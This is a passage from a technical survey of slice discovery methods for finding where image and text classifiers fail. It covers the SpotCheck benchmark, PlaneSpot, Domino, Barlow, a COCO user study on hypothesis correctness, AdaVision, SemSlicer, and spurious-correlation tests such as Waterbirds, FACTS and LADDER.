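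A tester can't get that knowledge for ordinary data, because it would mean listing every coherent group of images and measuring the model on each one. When Chung and colleagues planted slices by flipping labels, they scored Slice Finder only on the planted ones, because they did not know which other slices were problematic. Chen and colleagues write that error slices have no ground truth, since different people may describe the same group of images in different ways. Checking that a returned slice has a high error rate is not enough either, because a method can pick out the few misclassified members of a group that the model otherwise classifies well.

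Software testers have a similar problem. *GUITAR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that look for bugs in apps, plants defects in each app and counts how many an agent reports. A report that matches no planted defect may still describe a real bug that was already in the app, so the benchmark's developers check 20 unmatched reports per agent by hand. A slice is harder to check, because someone has to collect new images of the same kind and run the model on them.

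### Drawing the images from scratch

In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2023), Plumb, Johnson and colleagues avoided the problem by generating the images themselves. A program in their SpotCheck benchmark draws simple pictures that may contain squares, rectangles, circles and text. Each object is normal-sized or small, blue or orange, and solid or striped. The background is white or grey, and plain or speckled. A ResNet-18 classifies each picture by whether it contains a square.

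In each dataset, six to eight of these features vary at random and the rest stay fixed. A ground-truth slice, which the researchers call a blindspot, is a combination of five to seven features. One example combines a speckled background, an orange striped square, and some text. Also requiring the text to be orange makes the slice more specific and roughly halves its size.

To plant the failure, the researchers give every image in the slice the wrong label in the training and validation data, so the network learns to give the wrong answer on the slice. All other training and validation images, and all test images, keep their correct labels. Each model has one to three such slices, and the researchers checked that it was right about 99% of the time outside them and almost never inside them. With so few errors outside the planted slices, any other error slice would have to be very small.

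Two different sets of slices can describe the same failures. Suppose a model fails on every image with a circle and on every image that has text but no circle. These are the same failures as every image with text and every image that has a circle but no text. A method that returned the second description would be right about the failures but score zero against the first. SpotCheck prevents this by making any two slices in a model differ on at least two features that both specify.

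### Discovery rate and false discovery rate

Plumb and colleagues score a method in two stages. They first decide which returned slices match a ground-truth slice, and then whether the matching slices cover enough of it. A returned slice "belongs to" a ground-truth slice if its precision is at least a threshold λₚ. The researchers then pool all the returned slices that belong to the same ground-truth slice. If the pool contains at least a share λᵣ of that slice's images, the method has found it. Two rates follow:

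- **discovery rate** = ground-truth slices found / all ground-truth slices
- **false discovery rate** = returned slices that belong to no ground-truth slice / all returned slices

Suppose a model has one ground-truth slice of 100 images, both thresholds are 0.8, and a method returns three slices.

| Returned slice | Images | Of these, in the ground-truth slice | Precision | Belongs to it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
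| A | 50 | 45 | 90% | Yes |
| B | 40 | 38 | 95% | Yes |
| C | 30 | 6 | 20% | No |

If A and B have no images in common, together they contain 83 of the slice's 100 images. That is above 80%, so the method has found the slice and its discovery rate is 1. Neither A nor B alone would have been enough. C is too impure to join the pool, so its six correct images don't count toward the 80%. C also matches no other slice, so the false discovery rate is one in three. If ten of the ground-truth images were in both A and B, the pool would cover only 73% and the slice would count as missed.

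Pooling reflects how a person would use the results. Someone who sees one slice of zebras with people and another of zebras without people can work out that the model fails on zebras. The coverage requirement guards against returned slices that are too narrow. In one example from the 2022 Domino benchmark, the planted slice was people wearing glasses, but the images Domino returned showed men wearing glasses. Plumb and colleagues point out that a user could wrongly conclude that the model is biased by gender. Such a result still gets a perfect precision-at-10 score, no matter how many useless slices are returned with it.

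The researchers calculate the published false discovery rates more leniently than the definition suggests. Each method ranks its slices, and the researchers count only the slices down to the point where the method reaches its discovery rate. If A and B came first in the example, C would not be counted and the false discovery rate would be zero. The researchers also leave out every model on which the method found nothing.

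### PlaneSpot and Barlow

The same paper introduced PlaneSpot, a slice discovery method based on the idea that clustering is easier in fewer dimensions. It works on one class at a time:

1. Record the tested network's last hidden layer for each image.
2. Compress these values to two numbers per image with scvis, a tool that biologists use to identify cell types. Scale both numbers to run from 0 to 1.
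3. Add a third number, the network's confidence in the correct class multiplied by a small weight w.
4. Fit a Gaussian mixture to the three numbers. A standard statistical criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra clusters, sets the number of clusters.
5. Rank the clusters by error rate times number of errors. A cluster of 40 images with 20 errors scores 10, ahead of a cluster of ten images with eight errors, which scores 6.4.

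PlaneSpot's discovery rate depends on the number of dimensions it compresses to and on the compression method. On 50 separate SpotCheck models, the rate was 0.85 with two dimensions and 0.86 with four, but 0.66 with eight and 0.53 with 16. It was 0.86 with t-SNE, another method that keeps neighbouring points together, and 0.70 with principal component analysis, which preserves straight-line distances.

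Plumb and colleagues compared PlaneSpot with Spotlight, Domino and an older method called Barlow. Singla, Nushi and colleagues designed Barlow in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2020) to give engineers short rules about failures without hand-made attributes. It takes its features from a second network, trained on images that an algorithm has slightly altered to cause mistakes. Such a network's features tend to correspond to things people can see. Barlow keeps the 20 features that carry the most information about the tested model's failures and trains a decision tree on them to predict where the model fails. Each leaf of the tree is a candidate slice, which Barlow ranks by its error rate times its share of all errors.

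Barlow shows what a feature represents by displaying the images that activate it most, along with heatmaps of the relevant regions and versions of the images that exaggerate the feature. In one example, a standard ImageNet classifier was wrong on 30.9% of purses. One feature seemed to respond to buckles. The decision-tree leaf where this feature was weak had an error rate of 41.8% and contained 64% of all the errors on purses. Singla and colleagues concluded that the classifier relies too heavily on the buckle.

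### How much the four methods found

Plumb and colleagues ran the methods on 100 SpotCheck models, allowing each method to return up to ten slices. They repeated the test on photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects. The networks had to detect an animal, a vehicle or a piece of furniture. To plant slices such as "zebras" or "elephants with people", they mislabelled those images in training.

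Planting was less reliable with photographs. The researchers kept a model only if its recall, the share of relevant images it detected, was at least 20 points lower inside each planted slice than outside, which left 65 of 90. They also lowered both thresholds from 0.8 to 0.5. In a smaller third test, the planted slices were kinds of bird in OpenImages, another photo collection, and the coverage threshold was 0.3.

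| Method | Shapes: discovery rate | Shapes: false discovery rate | COCO: discovery rate | OpenImages: discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.39 |

On COCO, even the best method missed about half the planted slices, although a returned slice could be half wrong and still count as a match. Plumb and colleagues warn against using the results on shapes to estimate performance on real images. There is no false discovery rate for the photographs because the networks probably have natural error slices as well as the planted ones.

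PlaneSpot's lead is clear on shapes but less so on photographs. Its COCO result and Domino's each have a standard error of 0.05, so a difference of 0.10 is not conclusive. On OpenImages, the top three methods are too close to separate.

Spotlight beat Domino on shapes but did much worse on COCO. The embedding is part of the reason. Domino's CLIP embeddings may be poor at comparing drawings of striped squares, because CLIP learned mostly from photographs. When the researchers gave Domino the tested network's last hidden layer instead, its discovery rate on shapes rose from 0.64 to 0.80, level with Spotlight's.

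### What makes a slice harder to find

SpotCheck sets the number of slices, their specificity and their features independently, so the researchers could estimate the effect of each. As the number of slices in a model rose from one to three, discovery rates fell for every method and false discovery rates rose. This suggests that tests with one known slice per model overstate how well the methods work. Plumb and colleagues count the 2022 Domino benchmark among these tests, but Yu and colleagues found that many of its public settings list more than one slice.

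Every method except Spotlight also had more trouble finding more specific slices. A seven-feature slice is about a quarter the size of a five-feature one, so the methods have fewer failures to work with. This is bad news for safety engineers, because ordinary testing is most likely to miss unusual combinations of conditions.

Both effects reappeared on COCO, but only after the researchers trained new sets of models in which just one of the two factors varied. When they tried to plant several slices in one network, it was less likely to learn the specific ones, so the original models with more slices also had easier slices. Domino did better than PlaneSpot when a model had a single broad slice, such as "zebras", and PlaneSpot did better when it had several. An engineer who doesn't know how many faults a model has can't use this result to choose between the two methods.

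All four methods were also less likely to find slices that depended on whether the square was above or below the middle of the picture. The type of feature that defined a slice affected PlaneSpot and Spotlight, which use a layer of the tested network, less than Domino and Barlow, which use outside networks.

Settings had some of the largest effects. The researchers tuned one setting per method on 20 extra models whose slices they knew.

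| Method | Setting | Best discovery rate | At other values |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | Weight w of the confidence | 0.95 at 0.025 | 0.57 at 0 |
| Spotlight | Minimum weight of the region | 0.88 at 0.01 and 0.02 | 0.49 at 0.005, 0.48 at 0.04 |
| Domino | Exponent γ | 0.72 at 10 | 0.48 at 5, 0.60 at 20 |
| Barlow | Maximum depth of the tree | 0.48 at 11 | 0.07 at 3 |

Nobody can tune a method this way on a real model, because the true slices are unknown. A poorly chosen setting could halve Spotlight's discovery rate. Spotlight's two best settings gave the same average but differed in how well they found slices of different specificity, so there may be no single setting that finds every slice in a model.

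Singla and colleagues limited Barlow's trees to three levels so that people could understand the rules. At that depth, Barlow found almost none of the SpotCheck slices, which have at least five defining features. It needed up to 11 levels to find about half of them, and a rule with 11 conditions is hard to read.

### When two faults look like one

To see why the methods failed, Plumb and colleagues traced what happened to the images in each slice that a method missed. Many ended up in a merged slice, made up mostly of planted failures but from more than one ground-truth slice. Merged slices contained 57% of the images from missed slices for PlaneSpot, 39% for Barlow, 36% for Domino and 33% for Spotlight.

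Suppose a method returns a slice of 60 images, with 30 from one ground-truth slice, 28 from another and two from neither. Nearly all are planted failures, but the precision is only 50% for the first ground-truth slice and 47% for the second. The returned slice therefore matches neither and counts as a false discovery. An engineer who looked through it would search for a single explanation, although the failures have two.

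To check whether the embedding had caused the merging by placing the two slices on top of each other, the researchers looked at PlaneSpot's two-dimensional maps for the ten models where merging was most serious. In eight of them, a person could easily see the slices as separate groups, so the clustering step had failed to use information that was in the map. This is one reason they suggest showing the map to a person, who could draw the boundaries by hand.

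The other failures varied by method. Spotlight was the only method that left out a substantial share of the images (13%) altogether, because it searches for a few regions instead of dividing up all the data. For Barlow, the largest share of the images (44%) fell into slices with too many images from outside any planted slice.

### Do mislabelled slices resemble natural ones?

Natural failures rarely arise because every training image of some kind has the wrong label. Plumb and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether planted slices differ from natural ones. They tried two methods that were more realistic on 50 other SpotCheck models. When they gave wrong labels to a random half of the images in each slice, 36 of the 50 models learned all the intended slices. At 30%, the highest rate in the Domino benchmark, only five models did. When they left the slices out of the training data,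 none did, because the networks still recognised squares in combinations they had never seen.

Full mislabelling is therefore practical, but it probably makes the slices easier to find. To be wrong on striped orange squares with text and right on everything else, a network has to learn to recognise that combination. Its last hidden layer, which PlaneSpot and Spotlight search, must then separate those images from the others. A network that fails on a group because it saw few examples need not learn to distinguish that group. Sohoni and colleagues' 2020 argument about separation also supports this, since planted slices with almost no correct answers have nearly the largest possible gap in error rates.

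Natural failures can be much milder than planted ones. Plumb and colleagues drew two-dimensional maps to examine several failures that other researchers had reported in standard classifiers. Earlier work had suggested that an ImageNet classifier relied on people's hands to recognise tench, a freshwater fish that people often hold up in photographs. On the map, the classifier did as well on tench in nets as on tench in people's hands, but worse on tench underwater. Plumb and colleagues then collected 40 new pictures of each kind. The classifier recognised all 40 fish in people's hands, 39 in nets and 35 underwater. Five misses are little evidence, but even if the weakness is real, the classifier still gets 88% of the slice right, compared with almost none of a planted slice.

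The natural slices were also less neatly clustered. Frisbees without dogs or people were scattered over the map like outliers. The network's confidence in baseball gloves fell gradually towards a weak region, with no sharp edge where a slice could end. Tiger cats whose faces were not in close-up, a weakness that Barlow had reported, did not show up on the map. All three would probably be hard to find with a Gaussian mixture.

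Research on conventional software gives another reason for caution about planted failures. *Locating Faults with Program Slicing* (2021) compares techniques for finding the faulty statements in a program. ("Slicing" there means tracing which statements affect a value, not grouping inputs.) The techniques' effectiveness on artificial faults did not predict their effectiveness on real ones. Slice discovery has no comparable test, because nobody has a complete list of the natural error slices in a real model.

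### Later tests

Wang and colleagues reran SpotCheck in 2023 with a subset of its features to test their method, InfEmbed. InfEmbed uses influence functions, which estimate how much the loss on a test image would change if the network had trained without a particular training image. It groups test images whose losses depend on the same training images in similar ways, on the theory that the mistakes in a group share a cause.

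InfEmbed had a higher discovery rate than PlaneSpot (0.91 compared with 0.85), but also a higher false discovery rate (0.15 compared with 0.07). The uncertainty given for the 0.15 is 0.62, which is too large to be right for a rate between 0 and 1. The discovery rates for Spotlight, Domino and Barlow match those in the original paper to two decimal places, despite the change in features. They are probably copied, so they don't independently confirm the original ranking.

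SpotCheck may also favour InfEmbed, since mislabelled training images are an obvious cause of each planted slice. But InfEmbed did well on other kinds of planted failure too. On photographs in the 2022 Domino benchmark, its precision-at-10 was 0.65 on rare slices and 0.55 on correlation slices, compared with 0.40 and 0.45 for Domino.

PlaneSpot had led earlier, but it came last on that benchmark in Yu and colleagues' comparison. The difference may come from how the failures were planted, but Yu and colleagues also ran the methods on CLIP embeddings, whereas PlaneSpot's developers designed it for a layer of the tested network itself.

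More recent papers mostly return to measures that don't need a complete list of slices. *CB-SLICE*, from 2026, reports precision-at-10 and the share of each matched slice that comes from the ground-truth slice. The second measure covers more than the ten most typical images, but a method can still score well on both while returning many false slices and capturing only a small part of each true one.

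## A user study on COCO photographs: coherent slices that mislead

With no list of true slices to check against, an engineer has to look at the returned images, decide what they have in common and act on that description, for example by collecting more photographs of stop signs in snow. If the description is wrong, the effort is wasted, and retraining on the new photographs may make the model worse elsewhere.

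In most earlier papers, researchers checked only whether the images in a slice seemed to have something in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether the descriptions people wrote were true. The same four researchers had proposed such a test in an appendix to the SpotCheck paper.

### From photographs to written hypotheses

The researchers trained a ResNet-18 to recognise the 91 types of object in COCO. They planted no failures, because they wanted to study errors that arise naturally. They then picked five objects at random from those the network detected at least half the time: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli.

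For each object, they took the top four slices from Domino, the top four from PlaneSpot and four sets of randomly chosen errors, for 60 slices in all. The random sets represent what an engineer would see by scrolling through a model's mistakes. Every photograph contained the object, so every error was an object the network had missed.

The 15 participants were computer science students with some experience of machine learning. Each saw 12 slices, four from each source, without knowing which slices came from which source. Three people described each slice, which gave 180 hypotheses. Participants first saw 40 random photographs of the object and the network's overall accuracy on it. They then saw the slice's 20 most typical photographs, with red borders around the errors. They wrote down one group on which they thought the network did badly, clicked the photographs that belonged to it and rated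 how hard it was to describe.

In a pilot study, people often described slices by joining two groups, as in "silhouetted giraffe OR giraffe with striped animal". The final instructions allowed only one group per slice. That rule follows the usual assumption that each slice has one theme, but it puts merged slices at a disadvantage, and these were common on SpotCheck.

### Checking the hypotheses on other photographs

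A hypothesis counted as correct if the network's accuracy on matching photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than its accuracy on the object in general. To find matching photographs, the researchers used CLIP to rank the photographs of the object by similarity to the written description. They looked through the top 80 and kept the first 40 that matched.

They followed written criteria when sorting the photographs. For "people feeding a giraffe", for example, a photograph had to show at least one person, with food in the person's hand or the giraffe's mouth. They did not know which source had produced the slice or how often the network had failed on it. For comparison, they used the 100 photographs closest to a plain phrase such as "a photo of broccoli". They dropped 44 hypotheses for which they found fewer than 15 matching photographs, leaving 136.

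| Source of the slice | Photographs matching the description, out of 20 | Correct hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 12.9 | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 12.8 | 49% |
| Random errors | 8.8 | 35% |

Overall, 70 of the 136 hypotheses were correct. The group sizes in the appendix add up to 138, but the reported percentages and standard errors fit 32 correct hypotheses of 44 for Domino, 20 of 41 for PlaneSpot and 18 of 51 for random errors. These counts add up to 70 of 136.

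At the 20-point threshold, only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. PlaneSpot's lead over random errors could be due to chance, and so could Domino's lead over PlaneSpot (p = 0.06). People got about a third of their hypotheses right from random errors, so some of the success of both methods didn't depend on clustering. About half of the hypotheses people formed from PlaneSpot were wrong.

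### Coherence did not predict correctness

Participants found the slices from both methods easier to describe than random errors, but a description that fit more of the photographs in a slice was barely more likely to be a correct hypothesis. Johnson and colleagues measured coherence by the number of photographs that matched the description. For slices from the two methods, coherence had a rank correlation of 0.08 with the size of the accuracy gap and a correlation of 0.06 with whether the hypothesis was correct, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

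Among hypotheses that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses from the two methods. The table also shows that coherence was a poor guide to correctness, since Domino and PlaneSpot slices were equally coherent but led to very different shares of correct hypotheses.

With about 85 hypotheses, the data cannot rule out a weak relation, with a true correlation as high as 0.27. The random sets were less coherent and less often described correctly, so coherence may help to distinguish a slice from a collection of unrelated errors. But among slices a method had already returned, a better fit gave no extra assurance that the description was correct.

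### Selection on error

Johnson and colleagues think this happens because the methods are designed to look for high error, so they can pick out the failures within a group and leave out the successes. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a model that is right on 90% of images of "zebras with people". If a method returns only the other 10%, the slice is coherent, because every image shows zebras with people, but it wrongly suggests that the model always fails on such images.

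The size of the distortion is easy to calculate. Suppose the model is right on a share p of a group, and a method puts each misclassified member into the slice with probability a and each correctly classified member with probability b. The expected accuracy in the slice is then roughly

pb / (pb + (1 − p)a)

Take 200 images of zebras with people, 180 of them classified correctly.

| Errors included (a) | Correct answers included (b) | Images in the slice | Accuracy in the slice |
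|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 20 | 0% |
| 100% | 5% | 29 | 31% |
| 20% | 20% | 40 | 90% |

When a and b are equal, they cancel and the formula gives p, the true accuracy. Someone who searches for more images of zebras with people, using only that description, has no reason to favor images the model gets wrong, so a and b should be about equal. A fresh sample of 40 such images would contain about four errors, and the engineer would see that the model has no serious weakness there.

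Domino and PlaneSpot are open to this bias because they use the model's output to form groups. Two similar photographs can land in different slices if the model got one right and the other wrong. A slice defined by named attributes, such as "hat and female", contains every image with those tags, so the model's errors don't affect which images it includes. But a search through thousands of attribute combinations can still favour groups whose error rates are high by chance.

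Plumb and colleagues point out that the fresh images can come from the dataset that the method searched, provided that they are chosen using only the description. But the person based the description on errors in that dataset, and some of those errors may be accidental. Using images from a separate source guards against this too.

Selection on error may not explain all the wrong hypotheses, because a person can also describe something the images share that is unrelated to the failures. The study did not measure how often each problem occurred.

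### Three readers of the same slice

All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the 40 slices from Domino and PlaneSpot. Two of the three agreed on another 45%, and all three differed on the remaining 30%. For one PlaneSpot slice, all three described broccoli on pizza.

Even these figures come from a lenient standard, under which a pair of descriptions was counted as equivalent if either of two annotators thought so. Of the 120 pairs, 48 met this standard, but both annotators considered only 26 equivalent.

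The name given to a slice therefore depends partly on who examines it. Johnson and colleagues suggest that teams could use this disagreement by treating each description as a separate hypothesis. In a safety review, the team would test every description on new images instead of settling on the most popular one.

### How the choice of new photographs affects the result

CLIP does not return a random sample of the photographs that fit a description. The network detected broccoli in 88% of the 100 photographs closest to "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all the broccoli photographs. This may be because CLIP ranks clear, unobstructed views higher. The network detected skis in 62% of CLIP's sample and 74% of all the ski photographs.

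This is why the main test compares one CLIP sample with another. Suppose the network detects broccoli in 60% of the photographs that match a hypothesis. That is 28 points below its accuracy on CLIP's general sample, so the hypothesis counts as correct. But it is two points above its accuracy on all broccoli photographs, so the hypothesis would count as wrong against that baseline.

The researchers tried both that baseline and a contrastive search, which ranks photographs by how much better they fit the full description than the object's name alone. In a trial with five descriptions, the contrastive search returned matching photographs 75% of the time, compared with 48% for the baseline. Its matching photographs were also harder for the network, which was right on 30% of them, compared with 47% of the baseline's.

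| Correct hypotheses | CLIP sample as baseline | Whole class as baseline | Contrastive search, whole class as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| All | 51% | 37% | 68% |

The three sources rank in the same order every time, and coherence never predicts correctness. The percentages are much less certain, because Domino's 73% depends on the particular way hypotheses were checked as much as on Domino itself.

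The study is also narrow, covering one network, five kinds of object and students who saw only 20 photographs per slice. The hypotheses aren't independent, since each participant wrote 12 and each slice received three. Radiologists looking at X-rays might do better, because they know which differences matter. But some descriptions, such as stop signs "far away from the camera", are too vague to check, and expertise would not necessarily solve that problem.

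### AdaVision: letting people steer the search

Several participants wanted to see more photographs than the 20 in the slice. One wanted to retrieve others while writing a description, to find out how good it was. AdaVision, a tool from 2023 that Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, describe, works in this way:

1. The user types a description, such as "stop sign".
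2. CLIP retrieves matching images from LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images with captions, and the model under test runs on them.
3. The user marks some of the results as passed, failed or off-topic.
4. The next search combines the description with up to three of the marked images, with priority for failures, and so moves towards similar images.
5. The user can change the description at any point. GPT-3, a language model, suggests further groups to try.

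Forty people with training in machine learning used AdaVision to test an image classifier, an object detector or a captioning model. Each also spent 15 to 20 minutes with a simpler version that searched only by the description. They found nearly twice as many failures with the full version. Twelve of the 40 found at least two failing groups with it, compared with one person using the simpler version. One group was stop signs partly covered by snow, which Google's commercial detector missed.

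AdaVision searches for failures, so the failure rate a user sees during a session is also biased by selection on error. For their comparison with Domino, Gao and colleagues therefore retrieved new images using only each group's description. They left out images that users had already seen and checked the first 50 that matched. The table gives average failure rates for six kinds of object. ViT-H/14 is a large image classifier, and ResNet-50 is a smaller one.

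| Source of the description | ViT-H/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| AdaVision users | 28.5% | 56.9% |
| Domino, captions from the language model BERT | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino, captions from the captioning model OFA | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| Name of the object only | 1.3% | 15.7% |

Gao and colleagues summarise the advantage as two to three times the failure rate of automatic clusters, but the ratios in the table run from 2.2 to 3.9. The averages exclude the 62% of BERT captions and 33% of OFA captions that were nonsensical or didn't refer to the right object. Some of the remaining captions described their images well but not the reason for the failures. For example, ViT-H/14 failed on only 10% of new images of "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom".

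The comparison puts Domino at a disadvantage. Domino could search only ImageNet's 50 validation photographs per category. ViT-H/14 failed on about 11% of these, so Domino had around six errors per category to form five slices from. AdaVision users could search five billion images, and the researchers kept the five groups per category with the most failures. People also never looked at Domino's slices in this test. In the COCO study, where people did look at Domino's slices, nearly three-quarters of their hypotheses were correct.

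The groups that users found were still useful for repair. The researchers retrained ViT-H/14 on 600 images, 20 from each of its 30 groups, and accuracy on other images from those groups rose from 72.6% to 91.2%. They also tested related groups on which the repair might have reduced accuracy. For example, the classifier had mistaken lemons next to tea for consommé, so they tested it on real consommé. Accuracy on these control groups went from 91.3% to 91.9%, whereas the teddy-bear repair with HiBug2 had reduced accuracy elsewhere.

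AdaVision depends on CLIP and a huge collection of everyday images, so it is less suitable for X-rays or satellite photographs. It also finds only groups that a user thinks to try or that GPT-3 generates.

### SemSlicer: finding every member of a group

Checking a hypothesis on 40 images does not establish how the model performs on the rest of the group. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) address this problem for text in *What Is Wrong with My Model?* They present SemSlicer, a tool that labels every item in a dataset as inside or outside a described group.

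Suppose an engineer notices that a classifier for toxic comments wrongly flags several harmless comments about Muslims. A search for the words "Muslim" and "Islam" would miss many related comments. SemSlicer instead turns the topic into a yes-or-no question. In its most accurate automatic setting, GPT-4 answers the question for eight sample comments, and a smaller language model labels the whole dataset using those answers as examples. Neither model uses the classifier's errors to decide which comments belong in the slice.

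Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 groups with known members. Its average F1 score was 71.6%, rising to 75.9% when a person helped write the instructions. They then compared a classifier's accuracy on each retrieved group with its accuracy on the whole dataset. The classifier was significantly less accurate on seven of the 26 true groups. SemSlicer identified all seven and wrongly flagged one other. Labelling 6,000 comments cost about $1.70, compared with an estimated $432 for human workers.

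An imperfect group can be good enough because random labelling mistakes mostly shrink an accuracy gap, as wrong CLIP tags do for pedestrians. The false alarm about comments on gay people is an exception. The classifier's accuracy was 70.6% in the true group and 63.8% in the retrieved one, so the labelling mistakes must have been related to the classifier's mistakes.

SemSlicer also can't fix an unclear description. In a case study, one researcher asked for texts about gender and got many that merely contained words such as "he" or "she". The researcher was interested in imbalances of power and had to change the description.

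### User studies since 2025

Newer tools often come with a user study, but these studies tend to measure other things. *Divisi* (2025), an interactive tool for finding subgroups, had participants think aloud as they explored data on airline passengers' satisfaction. Twelve participants filled in a questionnaire about the usefulness of *CLEAR* (2025), a tool that summarises language models' recurring errors. Such studies can show whether people like a tool and how they use it, but not whether their hypotheses are true, because a person may find a false hypothesis just as useful as a true one.

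The evaluation in *ProbeLLM* (2026) addresses the question more directly. Five annotators judged whether descriptions of language-model failures were correct and useful. They also tried to spot an example that did not belong in each cluster, called an intruder. The intruder test is a sensible measure of coherence, but the COCO study gives little reason to treat a high score as evidence that the model fails on other inputs of the same kind.

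Coherence is also still one of the goals of new methods, including MCSD from Yu and colleagues. Selection on error should affect MCSD less because it can also return correctly classified images, though it still rewards high loss. *GH-ESD* predicts that automatic discovery will have to work more closely with human reasoning, partly because automatically generated hypotheses may be incomplete.

Researchers can also form hypotheses without looking at the model's errors. Chen and colleagues asked a GPT model to predict difficult combinations of attributes from only a description of the task. ResNet18's performance on the predicted groups of bears was 18.4% below its overall level, a larger drop than for groups derived from known error slices. For object detection, the drop was 18.0%, much smaller than for groups derived from known slices.

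## Waterbirds and its successors: recovering failures caused by spurious correlations

Developers usually test a new slice discovery method on data with a known failure, often one caused by a spurious correlation. This is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but is not part of the task. The standard example is Waterbirds.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto scenes of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training data, the background nearly gives the answer away:

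| Training images | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that used only the background would be right on 4,555 of these 4,795 images, or 95%. It would fail on the two ground-truth slices, landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. In the official validation and test data, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so the background no longer predicts the kind of bird.

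Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet50, a common image network, until it classified every Waterbirds training image correctly. Its accuracy was 97.3% on test images drawn in the same proportions as the training data, but only 60.0% on its worst group. On CelebA, where 1,387 of the 162,770 training portraits show blond men, a hair-colour classifier had an accuracy of 94.8% overall and 41.1% on its worst group.

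Two later tests, MetaShift and NICO++, use ordinary photographs. In the cat-and-dog version of MetaShift, most cats are indoors and most dogs are outdoors. NICO++ has six classes, such as birds and plants, and six contexts, such as grass, water and dim light. Testers pair each class with one context in most of the training images, which leaves five unusual contexts per class, or 30 ground-truth slices in total.

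### FACTS: strengthening the shortcut first

A large network can memorise the exceptions to a shortcut, which makes them harder to tell apart from the other images. *FACTS* (Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) therefore trains a second network that relies more heavily on the shortcut, and uses that network to find slices.

They do this with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that pushes a network towards simple rules. Sagawa and colleagues had already seen the effect in 2019. With a strong penalty, average accuracy on Waterbirds fell only to 95.7%, but worst-group accuracy fell from 60.0% to 21.3%. On the version of NICO++ with a 95% correlation, FACTS widened the gap in training accuracy between typical and unusual contexts from 0.1 to 23 points.

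The user can set the penalty without knowing the shortcut. FACTS tries several strengths and keeps the one at which the probability of the correct label varies most within each class. If every image in a class gets a probability of 0.9, the variance is zero. If 95% of the images get 0.9 and the other 5% get 0.1, the variance is 0.03, which suggests that the network has split the class in two.

FACTS finds slices with a mixture model like Domino's, with two main changes. It fits a separate mixture to each class, and it replaces the predicted label with the biased network's logits, the raw scores behind its probabilities. The table gives precision-at-10. Failure Directions, an older method, trains a linear classifier to separate mistakes from correct answers and can find only one failure per class.

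| Dataset | FACTS | Domino | Failure Directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| CelebA | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| NICO++, 75% correlation | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| NICO++, 90% correlation | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| NICO++, 95% correlation | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.19 |

Domino and FACTS perform similarly on Waterbirds and CelebA but differ on NICO++. Much of the difference comes from the logits. When Yenamandra and colleagues replaced the logits in FACTS with the predicted label, precision on the hardest version of NICO++ fell from 0.62 to 0.38. Using the logits without any CLIP embedding still gave a precision of 0.58.

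Even so, FACTS found only part of each slice. If a true slice had 50 images, the researchers took the 50 most typical members of the best-matching predicted slice and counted how many belonged to the true slice. By this measure, FACTS recovered 34% of a true slice on average, and Domino recovered 15%. FACTS also fits 36 slices per class, or 216 on NICO++, so an engineer has to rely on its ranking of slices by accuracy to choose which to inspect.

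FACTS assumes that each image has at most one spurious attribute, and it looks only for failures caused by correlations. Its slices also come from a network that the researchers deliberately made worse, so an engineer would still have to measure how the deployed network performs on them.

### Bias-to-Text and LADDER: putting failures into words

Bias-to-Text, which Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023) present in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, starts from captions. A captioning model describes every misclassified image of a class, and a keyword extractor picks out the common words. CLIP then scores each word:

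score = average similarity to the misclassified images − average similarity to the correctly classified images

For misclassified waterbirds, "bamboo" scored 2.85, while "bird" scored close to zero because it fits both groups equally well. "Bamboo" is more precise than the official label "land", and it is correct, since the land backgrounds in Waterbirds are scenes of forests and bamboo forests. For blond people in CelebA, the method returned "man".

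Kim and colleagues support the score by reporting its correlation of −0.95 with a measure of accuracy for each keyword. But they compute both numbers from the same CLIP similarities, so we should expect a strong correlation.

The method also found failures that nobody had deliberately built into the data. A standard ImageNet classifier tended to mistake ants for bees in pictures whose captions included "flower". On Dollar Street, a collection of photos of household objects from countries with different incomes, the keyword for misclassified wardrobes was "cave", because wardrobes in poorer homes often stood in dark rooms.

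LADDER, from Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, looks instead for what the failures lack:

1. Translate the classifier's features into the embedding space of a vision-language model.
2. For one class, subtract the average embedding of the misclassified images from that of the correctly classified ones.
3. Retrieve the 100 or 200 sentences closest to this difference from a collection of captions or medical reports.
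4. Have GPT-4o, a language model, read the sentences and propose attributes that the classifier may depend on, with several test sentences for each.
5. Use the similarity between the images and the test sentences to find images without the attribute. If their error rate is at least ten points above that of the class, they form an error slice.

LADDER does not give its language model any images, and the experiments cost about $28 in total. Because it uses whole sentences, LADDER can find relations that a list of keywords would miss. In one class of an artificial dataset, a yellow box was always to the left of a red box, and LADDER identified their relative position as the shortcut.

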